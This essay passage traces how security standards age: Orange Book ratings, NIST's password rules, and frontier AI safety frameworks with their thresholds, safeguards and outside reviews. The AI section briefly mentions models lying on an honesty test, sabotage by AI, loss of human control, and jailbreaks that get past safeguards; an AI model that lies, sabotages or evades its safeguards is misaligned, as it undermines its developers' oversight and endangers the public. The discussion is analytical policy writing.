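A buyer could learn very little about any of this from an Orange Book rating. On an A1 system, a payroll clerk with permission to write to the salary file could double their own pay. The label rules even let an uncleared user write to a Secret file they could not read, because writing to it revealed nothing. Only the file's list of permitted users could prevent this.

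The Department of Defense had wanted the Orange Book to reach these customers. The book's section "A Need for Consensus" conceded that many people thought the requirements suited only national security, and tried to show that they applied to everyone. The center also took Clark and Wilson's criticism seriously. It co-sponsored a three-day meeting in October 1987 in response to their paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

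Clark and Wilson argued from accounting practice and did not survey customers. The contrast between military and commercial needs can also be overstated, since an army needs its target coordinates to be correct and a business has trade secrets to protect. But they were right that the military's labels would not suit most companies. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. The ratings were based on the military's idea of security, and the higher ratings were of little use to anyone else.

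### What happened to the products

Manufacturers had trouble earning even the lower ratings. The first public draft of the Orange Book gave examples for each class and named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2. When RACF finished its evaluation in 1984, it got only a C1. People at the time attributed this to RACF not clearing storage before reusing it. IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the computer too much. A rival product that did clear storage got a C2.

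The center had removed the examples from later drafts, so evaluators had to interpret the wording without them. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and agreed on what phrases such as "named objects" meant, but the evaluators and manufacturers who used the criteria did not share that understanding. They disagreed, for instance, about whether the log had to cover operators who could walk up to the machine and take its disks. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

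Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products. This was reasonable, since it is hard to judge a system without knowing how it works. But manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators without guiding the engineers. Power noticed the same thing in British audits.

The center's staff had expected companies to start at C2 and climb. They called B1 "training wheels" for the higher classes. Lipner lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions:

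| Class | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

About four-fifths of the evaluations were therefore at B1 or below. In 1990 the computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its attempt at a high rating, the last by a major manufacturer, because too few customers wanted the product. Lipner worked for Digital and was also a reviewer of the Orange Book.

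Demand was low partly because government agencies bought few of the highly rated systems. In the late 1980s the center adopted the more modest slogan "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. Manufacturers had completed only 30 evaluations by the end of 1992, but the pace later rose, and they completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995.

Systems in the upper classes were also awkward to use. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system built on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. The second rule forbids writing down, so an officer who had just read a Secret message could not send an unclassified reply. Designers therefore exempted some programs, called *trusted subjects*, from the rule. The proof did not cover what these programs did, so each exemption weakened the guarantee.

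*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger (1997), identifies trusted subjects and covert channels as two reasons why formal analysis of security was harder than it first appeared. MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) discusses this history alongside other disputes about whether mathematics can show that a computer deserves trust. In this case, the mathematical results held for the model, but the people using the computers needed to do things that the model did not allow.

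Networks made the ratings even less relevant. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, says in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. The center published a separate interpretation for networks in 1987, but a product could still earn a rating without being evaluated under it. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, after Microsoft had already released the next version. The rating was for a machine with no network connection, so a buyer who connected the computer to an office network was no longer using the configuration the evaluators had approved.

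The Department of Defense had warned that a product's rating did not make it suitable for a particular use, and that an official still had to approve each installation. As with the cautions at the front of the DSM, it's doubtful that many people took this in.

### Letting buyers and makers choose

Other countries had written their own criteria, so a company that sold its products abroad might have to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries agreed on a replacement, the *Common Criteria*.

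The Common Criteria let security requirements vary by product instead of ranking all products on a single scale of features. A group of buyers can write a *protection profile*, which lists what they need from a type of product, such as a firewall. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which states the threats its product should resist, the conditions it depends on and the protections it offers. Evaluators then check the product against the target and record how thoroughly they checked on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

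This answered Clark and Wilson's complaint, because a bank could now ask for correct records and an army for secrecy. But it moved the hard decision to whoever writes the target, much as Guide 51 leaves tolerable risk to the people who draft a standard. In 2002 Windows 2000 was certified at level 4. The profile it met assumed that users were not hostile and that attempts to break in would be accidental or casual. This assumption fit poorly with the internet, where anyone could attack the system. Putting it in writing was an improvement, but a customer who saw only the level would not have known about it.

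More importantly, the evaluated products did no better under attack than others, according to Lipner, once independent researchers began making a business of finding security holes in commercial products in the late 1990s. He gives no figures, but the organizations running the evaluations began to question the process as early as 2005, and eventually decided that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit. In 2014 the American body announced that evaluating whole operating systems was not worth the cost, and that it would instead run narrow tests of specific features. Giving up the kind of evaluation at the centre of the Orange Book took just over thirty years, compared with about four for NACA's engineers to drop the phugoid rule. It took longer partly because a break-in may happen years after an evaluation, and to a product that has changed since.

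### What remained

The Orange Book gave people a common vocabulary. Security specialists still distinguish discretionary from mandatory controls and look for covert channels. A buyer could write "C2" in a contract and a manufacturer would know roughly what to build. The tiered safety levels that some AI companies later adopted are appealing partly for the same reason. The 2013 blog post *Musings on a Book of Orange* praises the packages of requirements as well thought out, although they fitted few products beyond the kind they were written for.

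Individual logins, file permissions and activity logs are now ordinary parts of an operating system. Most major manufacturers put their systems through a C2 evaluation, so the ratings probably sped up the adoption of these features. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. Customers with many users on one machine had other reasons to want them, and there is no comparison group of manufacturers unaware of the Orange Book.

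Lipner concludes that the harm outweighed the good, mainly because researchers and companies spent years on mandatory controls, formal models and documents that few customers used. That may be too harsh on mandatory controls. The National Security Agency later developed a version of them for Linux, and Google built it into Android. Hundreds of millions of phones now have these controls, which their owners cannot easily switch off. The phones use them mostly to stop apps from interfering with each other or with the system, a problem that hardly anyone had in 1983.

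## Password rules and how long a mistaken standard lasted

It is easier to tell how long password rules lasted after the evidence turned against them than it is for the Orange Book's ratings, because nobody can say exactly when the evidence turned against the ratings. For years, employers and websites made people choose passwords with a capital letter, a number and a symbol, and many also made them pick a new one every few months. Researchers published strong evidence against these rules in 2010, but some organizations still enforce them.

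The rule about mixed characters comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager there, wrote eight pages on password strength, which NIST issued in June 2004 as Appendix A of its Special Publication 800-63. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for data to base the advice on but found none, and was under pressure to finish.

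### Eighteen, twenty-four or thirty bits

A *bit* here measures how hard a password is to guess. A fair coin toss is worth one bit because it has two equally likely results, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A password with k bits is as hard to guess as one picked at random from a list of 2^k passwords.

This is easy to calculate for random passwords, but most people choose their own. Burr and his colleagues therefore borrowed from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. The first letter was hard to guess and later ones were easier. In NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, they gave a password's first character 4 bits and each of the next seven 2 bits. They added 6 bits if the system rejected common words and passwords, which they called a dictionary check, and another 6 if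 it required both capitals and characters other than letters. For eight characters this gives:

| How the password was chosen | Calculation | Bits | Size of the equivalent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user, with no checks | 4 + 7 × 2 | 18 | 262,144 |
| By the user, with a dictionary check | 18 + 6 | 24 | About 17 million |
| By the user, with a dictionary check and mixed characters | 24 + 6 | 30 | About 1.1 billion |
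| At random, from the 94 characters on a keyboard | 8 × log₂ 94 | About 52 | About 6 million billion |

The estimate determined how many wrong guesses a system could allow. At one of NIST's security levels, an attacker guessing at the login page could have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of success over the password's life. Since 16,384 is 2^14, a system with 30-bit passwords could allow 2^30/2^14 = 2^16 guesses, or about 65,000. NIST gave the example of a system that locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and makes users change their passwords every two years. An attacker there would get 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses, well within the limit.

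Journalists later blamed Burr for the rule that people should change their passwords every 90 days. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, attributes the rule to the appendix, but the only intervals in the appendix's examples are two years and ten years. Forced changes were an older custom. The Defense Department center that produced the Orange Book had published a guideline on managing passwords in 1985.

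Burr and his colleagues acknowledged that they were making "a big assumption" in treating passwords as similar to ordinary English, and told readers to use the method only as a very rough rule of thumb. They predicted that people would put the capital letter at the start and the punctuation at the end, so they thought the benefit of mixed characters was "probably modest". They wanted data on real passwords, but the people who ran computer systems were understandably reluctant to share it.

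In August 2005, Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) repeated the appendix's 4-bit and 2-bit figures for government readers, who could then use them without reading the appendix itself.

### What leaked passwords revealed

The missing data became available when an attacker broke into RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted 32 million of its users' passwords online. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used these passwords to test NIST's formula. They ranked a sample of five million passwords by how common they were, then tried them in that order against a separate sample of one million.

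For passwords of at least eight characters with no other checks, the formula gives 18 bits. NIST's lower security level capped an attacker's chance of success at 1 in 1,024, which allowed 2^18/2^10 = 256 guesses. Those guesses should have opened no more than 0.1 percent of the accounts, but they opened 6 percent.

The formula failed because it described an average, while attackers try the most common passwords first. If one person in a hundred picks the same password, an attacker can open one account in a hundred with a single guess, however good the other passwords are. For the same reason, the formula was too pessimistic about less common passwords. It implied that about 65,000 guesses would open every account with a seven-character password, but after 50,000 guesses nearly three-quarters of the passwords with seven or more characters had still not been guessed.

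Longer minimum lengths did not fix this. When Weir and colleagues looked only at passwords of ten or more characters, the permitted guesses opened 7 percent of accounts. The formula gave credit for the extra length by allowing the attacker 2,048 guesses instead of 256. Banning the 50,000 most common passwords helped much more. With that ban and a seven-character minimum, the permitted guesses opened 0.85 percent of accounts, still almost nine times NIST's limit.

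The study is weaker evidence against requiring mixed characters. RockYou's users had not all faced the same rules, so Weir and colleagues could only examine passwords that contained capitals or symbols, without knowing whether a rule had required them. Passwords with symbols were harder to crack, but people who add a symbol without being told to are probably more careful in other ways. People who used capitals mostly did what NIST had predicted or capitalized every letter. The passwords also came from social networks, and people may choose better ones for a bank or an employer.

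### A new password every three months

The usual argument for forced password changes is that someone who steals a password will lose access when its owner replaces it. This argument holds only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that assumption with records from the University of North Carolina, which made staff and students change their passwords every three months.

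The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. They recovered many of the originals, and for 7,752 accounts they could test whether knowing an old password helped them guess a later one. A program that tried small changes to the old password found the new one in 41 percent of these accounts, in under three seconds on average. A thief would need the scrambled passwords and unlimited guesses to do this. Against a login page that allows only a few guesses, the program succeeded in 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

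These accounts were not a random sample, since Zhang and colleagues could only use those where they had already recovered a password. But even if the program would have failed on every account they left out, its success rate would have been

0.41 × 7,752/10,374 ≈ 0.31,

or 31 percent. Strong passwords did not reliably solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by estimated strength, the program found the new password in 54 percent of the weakest fifth and 22 percent of the next fifth, but in at least 40 percent of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest that people who have put effort into one good password may not want to do it again.

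Forced changes would therefore have shut out some thieves, though not those who did all their damage on the first day. But users had to learn a new password four times a year. Zhang and colleagues thought it might be appropriate to abandon forced changes. However, neither of the 2010 studies compared break-ins at organizations with and without the rules, which would have been the most direct test.

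### Seven years to change the advice

Burr, Dodson and colleagues published another edition of the guideline in August 2013, but NIST did not rewrite its password advice until June 2017. The new version largely followed British guidance from 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers. It advised organizations not to require a mix of character types or regular password changes. NIST explained that in practice the old rules had helped attackers and made things harder for users. In August 2017, Burr, who had retired, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret."

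NIST turned the advice into a prohibition in July 2025, when its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not" for both rules. Organizations that follow the guidelines must instead require at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, and force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. According to NIST (2025), the revision took almost four years and involved two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

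NIST took seven years from the 2010 studies to change its advice and fifteen to ban the rules. NACA's engineers corrected their phugoid rule sooner, partly because they could test it on another aircraft the following week, while NIST had to wait for data from the theft of 32 million passwords.

### The rules that stayed behind

Businesses that handle payment cards follow a separate standard, written by the PCI Security Standards Council. Version 4.0 came out in 2022, five years after NIST had changed its advice. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it raised the minimum password length from 7 characters to 12 and still required passwords to be changed every 90 days on accounts without a second form of login. The standard's text, as reproduced by WithPCI, also requires passwords to contain both letters and numbers, a kind of rule that NIST now forbids.

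The 90-day rule has become easier to avoid. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, it does not apply where people log in with a password and something else, such as a code from a phone. A business that relies on passwords alone can avoid it by automatically analysing the security of each account and adjusting access in real time. But a small shop that can't afford either must still make its staff change their passwords every 90 days.

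Other companies have built the rule into software and audits. NetSuite, Oracle's business software, applies it to anyone with permission to view unencrypted card numbers. As Oracle's *PCI Compliance Password Requirements* explains, if a company sets passwords to expire after 120 days, the software shortens this to 90 for those users, but it leaves a 60-day setting alone. Under an earlier version of the card rules, auditors checked the setting on a sample of systems, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 8.2.4*. The firm justified the rule by saying that a thief would lose access after 90 days at most, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues had found unreliable.

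Forced changes were also still common at universities and government organizations in 2018, when Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues reported two online surveys about workplace passwords in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*. The surveys found less harm than critics had feared. People who had to change their passwords did not report much worse habits, but they did not seem to choose stronger passwords either. The surveys relied on people's own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the university's records.

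### Why copies change more slowly

A company can stop its passwords expiring by changing one setting, and nobody has to retrain, whereas typists locked in to QWERTY would have had to retrain to switch. The obstacles are mostly in the checklists that other organizations use to judge the company.

People who copy a rule into a checklist usually leave out the reasons for it. Anyone who read NIST's appendix could see that the estimate depended on passwords resembling English, and would have known how the RockYou results affected the estimate. A manager who has only the checklist entry "letters and numbers, 90 days" can't tell which evidence would count against the rule.

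Each copy of the rule also has its own owner and timetable. After NIST changed its advice, the card council had to decide whether to follow, and then auditors had to revise their forms and software companies had to change their settings. A company subject to several checklists has to meet the strictest one, as Oracle's software does automatically, so it has to keep the rule until it has been removed from every checklist.

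The people who could drop the rule seldom gain much by doing so. A security manager who abolishes forced password changes has to defend that decision if a thief then gets in, while one who keeps them can point to a passed audit. The burden of remembering another password falls on employees. Auditors can check an expiry setting in seconds, but judging whether a list of banned passwords is good enough takes more skill.

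The PCI Security Standards Council has a reasonable argument for moving slowly. It points out that a business that stopped forcing password changes without other protections would not meet the intent of NIST's guidance either, which also includes limits on guessing and a list of banned passwords. The council adds that its rules may differ from other bodies' because it has to give specific directions that a broad range of businesses can carry out (PCI Security Standards Council, 2023). That might justify keeping the 90-day rule for businesses that have adopted nothing better, but it is harder to see how it justifies requiring letters and numbers.

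### In defence of the crude rule

Sophos News' *Why NIST's Bill Burr shouldn't regret his 2003 password advice* (2017) argued that Burr was being too hard on himself. In 2003 many systems would otherwise have had no rule at all, and some users would have chosen "123456", which a requirement for a letter and a symbol rules out. Whether the requirement made accounts safer overall depends on what people chose instead, and NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 guidelines, gives the discouraging example of someone who turns "password" into "Password1!".

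The stronger criticism is that the same document contained a better rule. Burr and his colleagues had also recommended rejecting at least 50,000 common passwords, the kind of ban that worked best in the RockYou test. If the organizations that copied the appendix had adopted that rule instead of the symbol requirement, users would have had less to remember and fewer passwords would have been easy to guess.

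NIST also deserves credit for publishing a numerical formula, because Weir and colleagues could then show that it was wrong by a factor of sixty. They could not have done that with advice to choose "strong" passwords. NIST has since stopped estimating the bits in passwords that people choose and relies mainly on length. Length is also a proxy, and NIST points out that a long password does not protect against a thief who tricks someone into typing it on a fake website.

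## How frontier AI safety frameworks are built

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly written their safety limits in words, and such limits are much harder to prove wrong than NIST's formula for password strength. A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which such a company describes how it will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

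### From threshold to release

The frameworks share a basic design. A company picks a few kinds of disaster to guard against, such as an attack with a biological weapon. For each, it describes a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would make the disaster more likely unless the company added protection. The company then tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, it adds *safeguards*, such as filters, limits on who can use the model, or protection against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone senior decides whether the safeguards are enough, and the company can revise the framework later.

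OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these steps in detail. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done with 2021 tools. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with a score set in advance. The tests use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker might get around refusals.

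The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies. If the group decides that the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

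OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", for models that could create a new kind of threat. It has not worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it promises to halt development of any model that reaches this threshold until it has worked them out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety margin because a model may improve between full assessments. Staff set an "alert threshold" that is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the capability level of concern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic previously attached a list of controls to each threshold but found this "overly rigid" for future models. It publishes a Risk Report on its models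 every three to six months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Stated aim | That "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" | "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm" | To address "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of models |
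| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control |
| Test for going ahead | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" |
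| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Revision | The board approves changes, and Anthropic logs them | Periodic review of the risk areas | Review at least once a year |

The three companies set thresholds for different disasters. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. Their aims differ too. A company that wants benefits to exceed harms could release a fairly dangerous model if it were useful enough, but a company that promises to minimize a risk seems to rule that out.

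Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than from what a model can do. It covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company introduced the framework in April 2026 as a more rigorous replacement for its earlier one.

xAI differs by using plain numbers. In the August 2025 version of its framework, it set out to keep its models' rate of lying below one in two on a test of honesty called MASK, and to have them answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, such as those about weapons. Anyone with the test can check the first figure. But a model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass, and neither number tells us how likely a disaster is. They recall the psychiatrist who required six symptoms of depression because six "sounded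 about right".

### Words that need a judge

OpenAI does define severe harm. It means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not say how unlikely such harm has to be. Suppose that one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, and another has a chance of one in a million. The expected losses are

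10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 deaths a year and

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

The Safety Advisory Group could find the risk "sufficiently minimized" in both cases or in only one, and nobody could show from the framework's text that the group was wrong. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. They cover the evidence that staff must collect, such as how well each safeguard works, not the level of risk that may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible but complained that, without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

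Google DeepMind calls the risk from a model acceptable once safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level", which is circular, but it lists factors to consider, including how many people will have access and how often people have attempted the relevant kind of misuse. It also admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it balances safety with innovation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Guide 51 let whoever drafts a standard or makes the product decide what risk is tolerable, and an AI company with its own framework is both the drafter and the maker.

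The companies have an excuse that aircraft regulators did not, because the Concorde calculation began with a known accident rate and no one has a rate for pandemics started with the help of AI. Any number would be largely a guess. But the Concorde regulators also guessed at two of their inputs, and they wrote the guesses down where critics could dispute them.

### Twice as fast, or five times

Anthropic and OpenAI do give numbers for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry about this because faster research could bring every other danger before anyone is prepared for it.

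One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity alone would not count, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

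OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a model that it judges to be a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind's lower threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Suppose automation has cut the time for a generation from 20 weeks in 2024 to 7 weeks today. Progress is almost three times as fast, which meets Anthropic's threshold. It doesn't meet OpenAI's threshold for speed, which would require a generation every 4 weeks. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's depends on what "substantially" means.

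A numerical threshold still requires judgment, because there is no agreed way to measure AI progress as a whole. METR examined Anthropic's own assessment with access to a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

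Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It explained, in a passage quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that it was going by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

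Outsiders can't easily check either statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have caused more disagreement.

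### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a framework can work when a test gives no clear answer. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if the model had passed a threshold.

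Claude Opus 4 did not clearly fit either description. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of causing mass casualties. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Even someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

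Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, in notes it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026). Separate AI models would check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower checks would look for misuse afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to any new *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Vetted users with a good reason could get looser restrictions. To make the model's weights harder to steal, more than one person would have to approve access to them.

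This was a sensible way to handle doubt, because Anthropic could protect people from the model without first settling whether it was dangerous. Colleagues who disagreed about the danger could still agree on the precaution. We don't know whether the safeguards have prevented an attack, since a year without one was likely with or without them.

The precaution also let Anthropic keep selling the model, though the filters might block some honest questions about biology. At higher thresholds, acting on doubt can be much more disruptive. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical level and the company has no safeguards specified for it. The document does not make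 clear whether being unable to rule out that level is enough to trigger the halt.

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026 about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It determined that the model had not, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

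### Safer than the competition

All three companies allow themselves to consider how dangerous their rivals' models are. *Marginal risk* is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company's strict safeguards on its own model may protect hardly anyone.

Suppose that the models already on the market create a 1 percent chance each year of a terrible attack, and that each new model of similar ability adds 0.1 percentage points. A company can fairly call its own contribution small. But if ten companies reason this way, the chance rises to

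1% + 10 × 0.1% = 2%.

The Concorde regulators avoided this problem by setting the total acceptable risk before dividing it among a hundred possible failures. No one has set a total for AI that could be divided in this way.

Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one of several factors when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. OpenAI's conditions are stricter. It may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

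Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. This promise doesn't cover the hardest case, which is a close race against a careless competitor. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead in such a race, it has to explain its reasoning, and its board and a separate trust have to approve the Risk Report. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's share of the total risk is small.

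The argument for considering what rivals do is serious, because a pause protects nobody if it changes nothing. But the company making this argument also profits from its conclusion, and usually can't see how well its rivals protect their models. A company can still act alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

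### Outside marks

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a research group. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores are for earlier versions of several frameworks, including Anthropic's.

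Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion. At least one company had already committed to each of these practices, which counters the complaint that the criteria are impossible to meet. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. Most frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk.

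Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps, including pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company to improve its own practice than as promises to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, also noted the frameworks' narrow scope and missing numerical thresholds.

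Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework obliges the company to do. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow something, and compared the risks it mentions with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those in the catalogue, and that its chief executive may still release models with very dangerous capabilities. This seems a fair reading of the text, since the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. But it doesn't show how often OpenAI's leaders overrule the group, and a company can behave better or worse than its rules require.

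Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, and checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality. A company could therefore raise its score by hiring someone to write a better document, as computer makers did for the Orange Book's evaluators.

The criteria also imply a particular idea of safety. Stelling and colleagues adapted them from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, where a company is supposed to state the probability and severity of the greatest risk it will accept, then show that it stays within that limit. A company that believes nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe loses marks for not giving one. Aviation is also a less straightforward model than it looks, if Downer is right that airliners became reliable mainly through lessons learned from crashes. Stelling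 and colleagues themselves warn that AI may not allow this kind of learning, because some accidents could be irreversible. Still, a stated limit would at least let outsiders notice when a company relaxed it.

Other assessors use different criteria. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, covers much that companies do outside their frameworks. An edition that Stelling and colleagues describe used 33 indicators in six areas. Two assessments may rank the same company differently because their assessors have different ideas of what makes a company safe.

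### The harms left out

None of the three main frameworks sets a threshold for discrimination, loss of privacy, lost jobs, or chatbots that worsen users' mental illness. The companies say that the frameworks are for the most severe risks and that other policies deal with the rest. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society, and Google DeepMind points to a wider set of practices for responsible AI. This division is reasonable as long as the other policies cover what the frameworks omit.

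The first version of OpenAI's framework included a threshold for persuasion, which tracked how well models could change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying the risk did not meet its new criteria. Under those criteria, a harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion by banning the use of its products for political manipulation, investigating influence campaigns, continuing its research and supporting laws on labelling AI content.

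A ban on political manipulation applies to users, and an investigation usually begins after someone has broken the rules. But OpenAI no longer named any level of persuasive ability at which it would have to hold back a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with much everyday persuasion, but argues that society could not deal with the extreme abilities the old Critical threshold described. It adds that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

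Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation and labelled it exploratory, though it calls its research on the subject "nascent". OpenAI might reply that nobody knows how to measure such abilities well, but Google DeepMind has the same difficulty.

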